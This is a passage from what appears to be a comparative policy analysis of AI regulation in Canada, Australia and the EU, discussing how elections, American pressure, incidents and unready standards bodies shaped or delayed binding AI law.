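Elections both helped and hindered binding law. After the elections of spring 2025, new ministers took over AI policy in Canada and Australia and did not take up the earlier plans, while the European elections of 2019 led to a Commission president who had promised AI rules. American pressure and the hope of investment mattered most in Australia, and Solomon's remarks suggest that competitiveness mattered in Canada too. A government worried about American pressure or growth can drop a bill whether or not it has voluntary principles, which fits Lyon's model better than the theory that firms had satisfied the public.

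Incidents seem to have done the most to restart stalled regulation, at least in Australia, but they also narrow its scope. A breach by a frontier developer's model led to duties for frontier developers. There has been no comparably public scandal over a recruitment tool, which may be one reason employers there still face no AI-specific duties.

Passing a law early does not always prevent delay. The EU had its law by 2024 but postponed the central duties because the standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Australia would probably have had the same problem if it had passed the mandatory guardrails in 2025. They required conformity assessments, and the country then had no AI Safety Institute, no dedicated regulator, and few auditors able to do the assessments.
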